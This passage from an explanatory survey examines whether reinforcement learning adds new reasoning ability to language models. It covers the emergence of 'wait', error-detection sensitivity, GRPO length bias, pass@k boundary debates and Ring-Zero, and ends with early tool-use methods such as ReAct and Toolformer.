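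General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B was the only zero-RL model that began to write "wait" regularly. Its base model had produced the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the model used it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often, in sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The increase persisted when the researchers changed the sampling settings. The same recipe left the larger Qwen3-14B just below the threshold, and a different recipe had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B.

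Kou and colleagues suspect that "wait" was latent in Qwen3-4B, because a late stage of its pretraining used more science, code and reasoning data. Nobody outside Qwen's developer can check whether those data contained reasoning traces. A single occurrence in the base model's output is enough to show that reinforcement learning did not have to create the word from nothing. But the base model almost never used it, so this run shows that reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior regular without new examples.

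The runs covered models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on English mathematics. They don't show what happens in larger models such as R1-Zero or Ring-Zero, a trillion-parameter model whose developers also report emergent reasoning. The word "wait" could have become much more frequent late in R1-Zero's training for the same reason as in Olmo 3, since the base model already used it occasionally.

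### Checking before reinforcement learning

A base model that never writes "wait" may still be able to find mistakes. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested this with 40 training checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The researchers gave each checkpoint a question and a worked solution with a deliberate error, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. In a harder test, they used the models' own failed solutions.

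After 198 billion tokens of pretraining, a small fraction of the total, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 could continue a faulty solution with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Across six sets of questions and 40 model versions, the models corrected at least one inserted error in 231 of 240 combinations, and at least one of their own errors in 154. Accuracy on the inserted errors rose fairly steadily with more pretraining. The models improved less clearly at correcting their own errors, though they became more likely to say that something was wrong.

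One success in a whole set of questions is a lenient standard, and the study counts any correct answer as at least "implicit" reflection, even if the model just ignored the faulty solution. Adding "Wait," also prompts the model to reconsider, so the researchers repeated one of the tests without it. Accuracy still rose with more pretraining but was lower than with the word, because "Wait," made the models acknowledge the error more often.

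In Kou and colleagues' tests, OLMo-2's finished 7-billion-parameter base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. Pretraining had apparently taught it to correct some errors when something drew its attention to them, but not to look for errors on its own, which a chain of thought also requires.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, showed that a base model's existing habits affect how much it improves with reinforcement learning. When they applied the same training to small Qwen and Llama models on the number puzzle Countdown, Qwen improved much more. Before training, Qwen already tended to verify its results, backtrack from dead ends, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, while Llama rarely did.

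To test whether these habits caused the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained them before applying reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen or more. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama must have benefited mainly from learning how to search, not from seeing correct solutions. In this experiment, people supplied the habits and reinforcement learning turned them into better performance. Qwen must have acquired the habits from its earlier training data.

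### What happens after a deliberate error

Reinforcement learning could still improve checking that began in pretraining. To measure this in Olmo 3, Kou and colleagues took the correct opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote a word such as "wait" within the next two sentences. A model that detects errors should write such words more often after 3 × 4 = 14, for example, than after 3 × 4 = 12.

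The results for "wait" alone, before and after zero RL, were:

| | Base model | After zero RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The last two rows use standard measures from psychology for tests of this kind:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the rate of alarms after an error, F is the rate of false alarms, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling errors from correct steps, and a lower c means it raises the alarm more readily in general. Olmo 3's d′ rose and its c fell. If it had only started to write "wait" more often, d′ would have stayed the same.

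This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3's response to errors, although the base model could already tell them from correct steps. The word is still an unreliable sign of an error for a reader. If one step in ten contained an error, about 21% of the base model's alarms would follow a real error at the rates in the table, compared with 24% after training. The test also covers only arithmetic mistakes that someone else inserted, and it records whether the model raises an alarm, not whether it repairs the mistake.

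Ten annotators looked for actual revisions in 60 sentences from Olmo 3's base model and the trained version. Based on their labels, an estimated 1.3% of the base model's sentences revised something, compared with 15.9% of the trained model's. The sample is small, but the difference agrees with the results for deliberate errors. Two language models also labeled the sentences, and the labels from one showed a decrease from 26.0% to 12.9% because it misclassified much of the base model's ordinary working as revision. Other studies that use language models to detect reflection, including *SimpleRL-Zoo*, could contain similar errors.

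More reflection does not guarantee better answers. Liu and colleagues picked questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reflect mostly when a solution has already gone wrong.

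### Why the answers grew longer

DeepSeek treated R1-Zero's growing answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues found another possible cause in GRPO itself. The version they analysed divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. With the advantage of −0.58 from the group of eight, a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives 0.00058. For correct answers, training favours shorter ones.

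They removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both ordinary GRPO and the corrected algorithm. Answers grew longer at first in both runs. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the rewards had levelled off. The corrected algorithm limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy.

It is less clear how much this bias explains the growth in R1-Zero's answers. DeepSeek's training formula does not include the division by length. The bias should also have shortened R1-Zero's correct answers, but they became about eight times longer, as did its wrong ones. Some of the growth probably occurred because longer reasoning was useful. An increase in length without a matching increase in accuracy is much weaker evidence of this, and several of R1-Zero's imitators were trained with programs that had the same length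 bias.

### Where the accuracy came from

The 17 models that improved without "wait" show that large gains do not require the word. Checking may still be necessary, since a model can check its work in other words. The median gain of 42.9 points may overstate how much mathematics the models learned, because the size of the gain depends on how testers prompted the base model.

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the MATH-500 problems in four ways:

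| Prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 69.0 |
| Four worked examples first | 61.6 |
| Qwen's own template | 50.6 |
| R1-Zero's template | 0.0 |

A researcher who trained this model with R1-Zero's template would start from a score of zero and could report an enormous gain, even if the training only restored what the template had disrupted. Liu and colleagues trained it with Qwen's template instead and reached 80.0%, which is 29 points above the base model's score with the same template but only 11 points above the base model's best score.

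The same problem affects the results without "wait". Kou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9% before training and 76.0% after. They sampled at temperature 1, while Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the 59-point gain must have come from getting the model to answer reliably in the required form. Kou and colleagues also note that Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scored only 10.8%, partly because of its template.

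This objection is weaker against R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base is much more likely than Qwen's models to continue a question instead of answering it, but R1-Zero's template helped it answer. A bad starting prompt probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 15.6% to over 70% on the AIME, though a better prompt might have made the rise smaller.

Pretraining also affects how much a model can gain. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B and tested them on MATH-500:

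| Pretraining | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| With extra mathematical text | 18.4 | 38.0 |
| With extra mathematical text, then questions joined to their solutions | 0.6 | 50.0 |

The third version had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest after it. Its developers had just trained it on a large collection of worked solutions, and the original Llama gained less than four points from the same reinforcement learning. The third version evidently already had knowledge that the template failed to bring out, so its two scores alone exaggerate how much it taught itself.

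Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy well above that of DeepSeek-V3-Base with the same template. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek gives pretraining much of the credit. It suggests that exposure to reasoning traces let the base model generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Comparing single-answer scores cannot show whether the trained model can also solve problems that the base model would miss in any reasonable number of attempts.

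## Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning ability?

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70% with one answer per problem. Its base model might still have been able to solve almost all of the same problems, only less often. Testing this requires giving both models many attempts, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did with a range of smaller models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Given enough attempts, the base models solved as many problems as the trained ones, and usually more. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the later research on the question responds to it.

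The dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check grades the model's own attempts. Researchers on both sides use "reasoning boundary" to mean the set of problems a model can solve at least once in a large, specified number of samples.

### Hundreds of attempts per problem

The argument runs as follows:

1. If training gave a model a new reasoning ability, the model would solve problems that its base model cannot solve in any realistic number of attempts.
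2. Over hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models solve at least as many problems as the trained models.
3. The base models could plausibly have written the trained models' solutions themselves.
4. So the training made existing solutions more frequent and added no new ones.

In their main mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem.

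The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt at each. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, picked for their strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind after enough attempts.

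Lucky guesses could explain this pattern, since a wrong solution sometimes ends in the right number. To check, the team took the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, those with a success rate under 5%, and read every solution that reached the correct answer. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23 of its own. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

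The evidence that base models could have written the trained models' solutions is thinner. It rests partly on the finding that the AIME problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved, and partly on perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ)),

where T is the length of the solution and P(yₜ) is the probability the base model gives to each token, given the ones before. For two AIME problems, the base model found the trained model's solutions about as predictable as the more typical of its own. Two problems is a small sample, and the measure is an average. If one token in a solution of 1,000 has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, yet that token could be the idea that solves the problem.

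The test can detect an expansion in reasoning ability. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved clearly more problems than the original across the whole range of attempts, while the version trained by reinforcement learning did not. This makes the reinforcement learning result harder to dismiss as a quirk of allowing many attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed a model through training and found that its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. The six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared gave similar results. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment over several turns might do more.

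### One in a thousand and one in a million

A model that fails 1,024 times may still have some chance of success. With the formula for pass@k, the numbers are:

| Success rate per sample | pass@256 | pass@1024 | Samples needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 64% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 10% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | about 690,000 |

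If all 1,024 samples are wrong, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%, but it could still be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the problem will almost certainly count as newly solvable under the test used by Yue and colleagues. Yet the base model could already solve it, in the sense that someone who drew a few million samples and checked them against an answer key would probably have found a solution. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, so if inability meant a success rate of exactly zero, training could hardly ever add a new ability.

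Losses of ability are uncertain in the same way. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, pass@1024 drops from 64% to 10%, and the model will probably appear to have lost the ability to solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would find a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries, so they limit their claim to practical numbers of tries. That is sensible, but it means that "beyond the base model" always depends on an unstated number of tries, k, and several of the later disagreements result from different values of k.

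### Gains without much teaching

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, a poor training signal might work nearly as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the correct answer.

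A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which can favour behaviour that is already common even when the rewards are noise. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, which happens to help it answer correctly. With random rewards, the share of its answers that used such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little. The experiment is a strong reason for caution about results that rest on Qwen2.5-Math alone, but it is much weaker evidence about what real rewards do over a long run.

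In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a response as correct if the right answer appeared in any of the boxes that models put around final answers. This more lenient marking raised the base model's scores on every test. They therefore interpret part of the gain from short training runs as the model learning to put its answer where the marking program looks for it.

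Karan and Du (2025) used no training in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their procedure repeatedly resamples parts of a base model's answer and favours versions to which the model assigns a higher overall probability. Bangera and Gupta (2026) write in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that this matches the performance that reinforcement learning would give. The procedure takes more computation per answer, but it never changes the weights, so whatever it finds must already have been in the base model.

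In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) identified directions in a base model's internal activity that correspond to particular kinds of reasoning step, then pushed the activity along those directions at suitable moments. This closed up to 91% of the performance gap to a reasoning model while altering only 12% of the tokens. But the base model did not pick those moments, and knowing when to check a result or try another approach is arguably a large part of reasoning well.

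That study compares a model before and after training, whereas Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints of its reinforcement learning, from step 200 to step 2,600. They inserted arithmetic errors into solutions the model had got right, then trained probes to detect these errors. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a faulty case above a sound one, so 0.5 is guessing. For one kind of error, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, a spread no larger than the statistical noise, and the scores for two other kinds were equally flat. The same method could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, with a score of 0.93, but hardly at all during the reasoning.

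The model's answers improved, but its internal record of its mistakes did not get clearer. This is compatible with Olmo 3's better response to inserted errors after reinforcement learning, since a model can learn to make better use of a signal that stays the same. But the improvement here was small, from 58.0% to 61.3% on GSM8K, and the first checkpoint had already been trained for 200 steps.

One of Bangera and Gupta's results departs from Yue and colleagues' pattern. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta take the coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, which is reasonable for the original 94.5% but hardly for the three extra problems.

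### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts correct answers that base models reach through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they count a sample only if its answer and its chain of thought are both correct. For example, if a base model reaches the right answer in 1% of its samples, its pass@256 is 92%. If only one in ten of those correct answers comes from sound reasoning, the stricter score is 23%.

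By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME even at 1,024 samples. The base model had been catching up partly through solutions with unsound reasoning.

This is hard to reconcile with the solutions that Yue and colleagues read by hand, where the base model usually had at least one sound chain. But their hand check covered few AIME problems. Among those with a success rate below 5%, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model to four out of six. Wen and colleagues could check far more samples because they used a language model as the judge, but such judges also make mistakes. One of the models that labelled Olmo 3's sentences for revisions got even the direction of the change wrong. The objection matters little for the programming results, where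 wrong reasoning rarely passes the tests and the base models still caught up.

### Problems gained and problems lost

The total number of problems a model solves doesn't show how many it gained and lost through training. Suppose a base model solves 80 of 100 problems when given 256 attempts at each. If training enables it to solve five new problems but it can no longer solve ten of the original 80, the total falls to 75 despite the five gains.

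Suqin Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems to see whether this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes. After each pass, they retested the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some had become solvable, mostly early in training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Some of the gains must be due to luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and could then be solved on a retest even without training.

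They blame the losses on where the training effort goes. With eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of one in eight, and pass@256 is then

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.

Further practice on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Over the last three quarters of training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. One success in eight tries is not quite enough to conclude that pass@256 cannot rise, because a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries will occasionally show a success in eight, and its pass@256 is only 23%.

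In the most informative experiment, the model trained only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails, so each wrong answer instead received a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from its failed attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. A fuller version of the method, which gives most of the weight to unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On three larger tests, the method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

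Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Most groups of eight attempts at such a problem contain no correct one, so the model gets no reward on it for long stretches. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and can eliminate the rare correct solution before training ever rewards it.

Zhou's safeguard tests each problem on the original model first. If none of eight attempts succeeds, the training holds the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying GRPO. In a study of 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved ones that the base model could solve, and the safeguard cut this to 91. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, the results with Qwen2.5-7B were:

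| | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with the safeguard | 29.0 | 73.0 |

Suqin Yuan and colleagues train hardest on the problems with no successes, while Zhou largely leaves them alone. Oddly, both remedies work, perhaps partly because each does less of the ordinary sharpening. In Zhou's single-run comparisons, stopping early raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.2%, and protecting a random 70% of the problems raised it to 69.7%. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) instead steer training towards weights that can change slightly without much effect on the reward, and report better pass@256 without losing single-answer accuracy.

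Given these results, the base model's ability to solve more problems in total is weaker evidence that training added nothing, though the results don't cast doubt on the finding that ordinary training reduces that total. Zhou explicitly says that the safeguard preserves solutions the base model already had and does not discover ones it lacked.

### Longer runs and a teacher's help

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They limited the model's drift from a reference copy and periodically reset that copy. The trained model beat the starting model at large k on many tasks, including some that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting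 model had performed worst.

*ProRL* started with a model whose developers had already fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, rather than with a base model. The paper is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, but it gives little support to the claim that this can happen without earlier training on a stronger model's reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that openly uses outside help. Each of three rounds starts by sampling the model 256 times on every training problem to find those just inside and just outside its reach. A teacher then supplies written reasoning for ten problems of each kind, the model learns to imitate it, and GRPO training follows. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell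 by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had not solved in 256 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

So few examples can hardly have taught the models much mathematics, and their main effect may have been to give GRPO some successes to reward. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model, already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 with one attempt, while a larger model of the same kind reached 89.5% in the study that traced the word "wait". Scores this low would result if long answers were cut off, and some of the improvement could then come from learning to finish in time. Even if all of the improvement is real, it doesn't count as a capability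 the models built for themselves, because they learned from a teacher's solutions.

### New skills from old ones

A model might gain a new ability by learning to combine steps it already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with invented functions that rearrange strings of letters. The function names were meaningless, so pretraining could not help. The model first learned each function separately. After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, it could also handle combinations of more than two. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

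*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains how such a gain can come from sharpening alone. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Slightly more than doubling the success rate on each step therefore makes the model about 70 times as likely to solve the whole problem.

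The experiments used four invented systems of symbols. In one, three-letter settings add up like positions on a dial, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families trained for 100 steps on single operations only, then attempted problems with two to five operations. The starting models had never solved some of these problems in 128 samples. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a success rate of at least one in eight, and the average rate within that 22.6% was about 60%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had handled well before training.

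The researchers call this a genuinely new capability, but by their own numbers that label depends on how many samples the model is allowed. A problem with a success rate of 0.24% has a 73% chance of going unsolved in 128 samples, which puts it in their category of problems the model cannot do. With the 1,024 samples that Yue and colleagues allowed, the same model would solve it at least once 92% of the time, and the improvement would count as sharpening. Both descriptions are correct and predict the same scores.

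### One trillion parameters

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero RL to a base model with one trillion parameters and, for comparison, to one with 104 billion. The training used reference answers but no human-written solutions. For harder problems, another language model compared the output with the reference answer.

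The larger model went through several stages. The first was reinforcement learning from the base model, with room for answers growing from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its answers became long and repetitive. The team therefore collected its shortest correct solutions, had the model trim them, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. More reinforcement learning followed. A last stage taught the model three lengths of reasoning and slightly lowered its best scores. The average accuracy with one answer was:

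| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion, first stage | 71.2 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 104 billion, fine-tuned on solutions from a first-stage model | 86.2 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| 1 trillion, first stage | 89.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| 1 trillion, fine-tuned on its own solutions | 92.3 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| 1 trillion, second stage | 93.5 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 78.1 |

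Tang and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 98.3% on AIME 2026 and 96.7% on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), so the trillion-parameter model was strong but not at the frontier. It reached a higher level than the 104-billion-parameter model and learned faster, training for 3,600 steps in the first stage compared with 5,200. Imitating good solutions then improved the smaller model more than those 5,200 steps of training on its own attempts.

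The team measured pass@1024 during early training to test whether reinforcement learning expands the boundary. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that "discovery" and "sharpening" are two phases of the same process. Yue and colleagues saw a steady loss instead, and size is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the base model rarely wrote out its reasoning, so part of the early rise could reflect learning to produce full solutions in the required form.

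They use "discovery" in a weaker sense than the word suggests, describing the gains as reasoning patterns that had been "dormant" since pretraining. They also hold that pretraining knowledge sets a "rigid upper bound", so reinforcement learning cannot invent a proof technique that is missing from the training text. Their experiments do not test this directly, because nobody removed a technique from the training text to see whether the model could recover it.

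The model's style does point to pretraining as a source. The trillion-parameter model numbered its steps and checked its results without being rewarded for it, while the smaller one needed a reward designed for that purpose. The larger model also wrote "brain fart" when flagging a possible mistake and "nailed it" when approving an answer, phrases that Tang and colleagues attribute to internet forums in the pretraining text.

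### Proofs that were in no training text

In 2026, AI models began to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried for years to prove. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson also reports OpenAI's proof of L = BPL, the statement that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

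Both questions were open when OpenAI's model answered them, so the proofs cannot have been in its training text. This refutes the idea that language models can only reproduce solutions they were trained on. Moshkovitz's description also counts against a strict reading of the "rigid upper bound", although a defender of that reading could reply that the new construction is made of older techniques.

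The proofs do not show which stage of training made them possible, because a finished proof looks the same whether pretraining or reinforcement learning supplied the idea. Sampling a base model for the same proofs would probably fail in either case. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it has less than a one in 10⁴⁵ chance of completing the proof. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. These figures are only an illustration, since real proofs allow for checking and backtracking, but they show that sharpening (making known kinds of step more reliable) could in principle turn a model that would almost never finish a proof into one that often does.

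### Which disagreements are about words

Both sides agree that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Hardly anyone disputes that the standard recipe also makes models lose some rare solutions. It is also widely accepted that a model learns little from problems it never solves, unless it is helped by practice on other problems, a changed reward or a teacher. Ring-Zero's developers, who report that training expanded the range of problems their model could solve, emphasise pretraining as much as the sceptics do.

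Some of the remaining questions are empirical. Researchers could check more of the base models' rare correct answers by hand to see whether they rest on sound reasoning. They could also test whether the gains at k = 256 persist at k = 100,000, though this would take far more compute. The early rise in Ring-Zero's pass@1024 needs to be replicated on another large model whose training text is public.

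More data would not settle other disagreements, such as whether a rise from 0.24% to 17% is a new ability, and whether combining known steps in a new order counts as new reasoning or as old reasoning done well. How researchers classify papers also depends on these questions. Cai and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' work as support for the optimistic view of reinforcement learning, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* lists the same paper under the view that training only elicits abilities the model already has.

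## Using tools without being shown how

The models in the dispute over reinforcement learning worked in text alone. When Qwen2.5-Math wrote a program as part of its reasoning, nothing ran it. When a model has tools, a separate program, usually called a harness, detects a call such as "Calculator(400 / 1400)" in the model's output, pauses the model, runs the call and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

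A calculator can raise a model's score even if the model has learned very little. Judging whether a model taught itself to use a tool therefore requires knowing what the tool did, what the model did, and how much anyone told the model about the tool.

### Four degrees of independence

A model can meet a tool in four ways:

- The prompt demonstrates it. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave PaLM solved examples that included searches of Wikipedia.
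- The prompt only describes it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, put instructions for a search tool in a Qwen model's system prompt.
- The tool is available, but nothing explains it. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, left boxes and ramps lying around a simulated room.
- The model builds it. In LATM, a system that *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes, a "tool creator" writes a Python function and tests it, and a "tool user" then runs it.

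These degrees describe only what the model receives during the task. Its training may already have included thousands of examples of the tool. A model that builds a tool on request shows less initiative than one that starts using a ramp nobody mentioned, even if building the tool takes more skill.

ReAct gave the model the most help. Yao and colleagues wrote six example solutions by hand for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and three for Fever, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Each example cycles through a thought, an action and the result of that action. The model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

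| Prompt for PaLM | HotpotQA (%) | Fever (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and voting | 35.1 | 64.6 |

PaLM did slightly worse on HotpotQA when it used ReAct to search Wikipedia than when it reasoned from memory. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of them with a plain chain of thought and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47% with ReAct, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

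ReAct also depended on its examples more than its reputation suggests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on tasks such as the text game AlfWorld and traced its success to how closely the examples resembled the task. Changes as small as replacing words with synonyms could hurt its performance.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to use tools without examples in the prompt. They started with GPT-J, the model from the STaR experiments, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. The method works as follows:

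1. Show GPT-J a few human-written examples of calls to one tool, and have it insert possible calls into ordinary web text.
2. Run each call and record the result.
3. Keep a call only if its result makes the text that follows easier to predict by a set margin.
4. Insert the surviving calls and their results into the original text, and fine-tune GPT-J on it.

The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where L = −Σ wⱼ log p(xⱼ).

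L measures how badly the model predicts the next tokens xⱼ. L⁺ is its value when the model is given the call and the result. L⁻ is the lower of its values with no call and with the call but no result. The weights wⱼ fall from 1/3 for the next token to 1/15 for the fifth and are zero after that, so the result has to improve predictions within those five tokens.

One text reads "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", and the model inserts Calculator(400 / 1400) before "29". Suppose it gives "29" a probability of 0.01 with no call, 0.02 after the call alone and 0.80 after the call and its result, 0.29. If nothing else changes, then

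L⁻ − L⁺ = ⅓ (ln 0.80 − ln 0.02) ≈ 1.23,

so the call survives with a margin of 1 but not with a margin of 2.

The filter is sensible but noisy. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text gave the length, scored 2.08. A call that divided 85 patients by 23, when the 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02. But a pointless Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, while a useful calendar call scored 0.33.

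After training, Schick and colleagues tested the model with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Missing facts, T-REx (%) | Word problems, ASDiv (%) | Questions about dates (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 31.9 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 43.9 |
| GPT-J, trained on the same text without calls | 33.2 | 9.6 | 2.9 | 45.6 |
| Toolformer, calls switched off | 34.9 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 46.7 |
| Toolformer, calls switched on | 53.5 | 40.4 | 27.3 | 48.8 |
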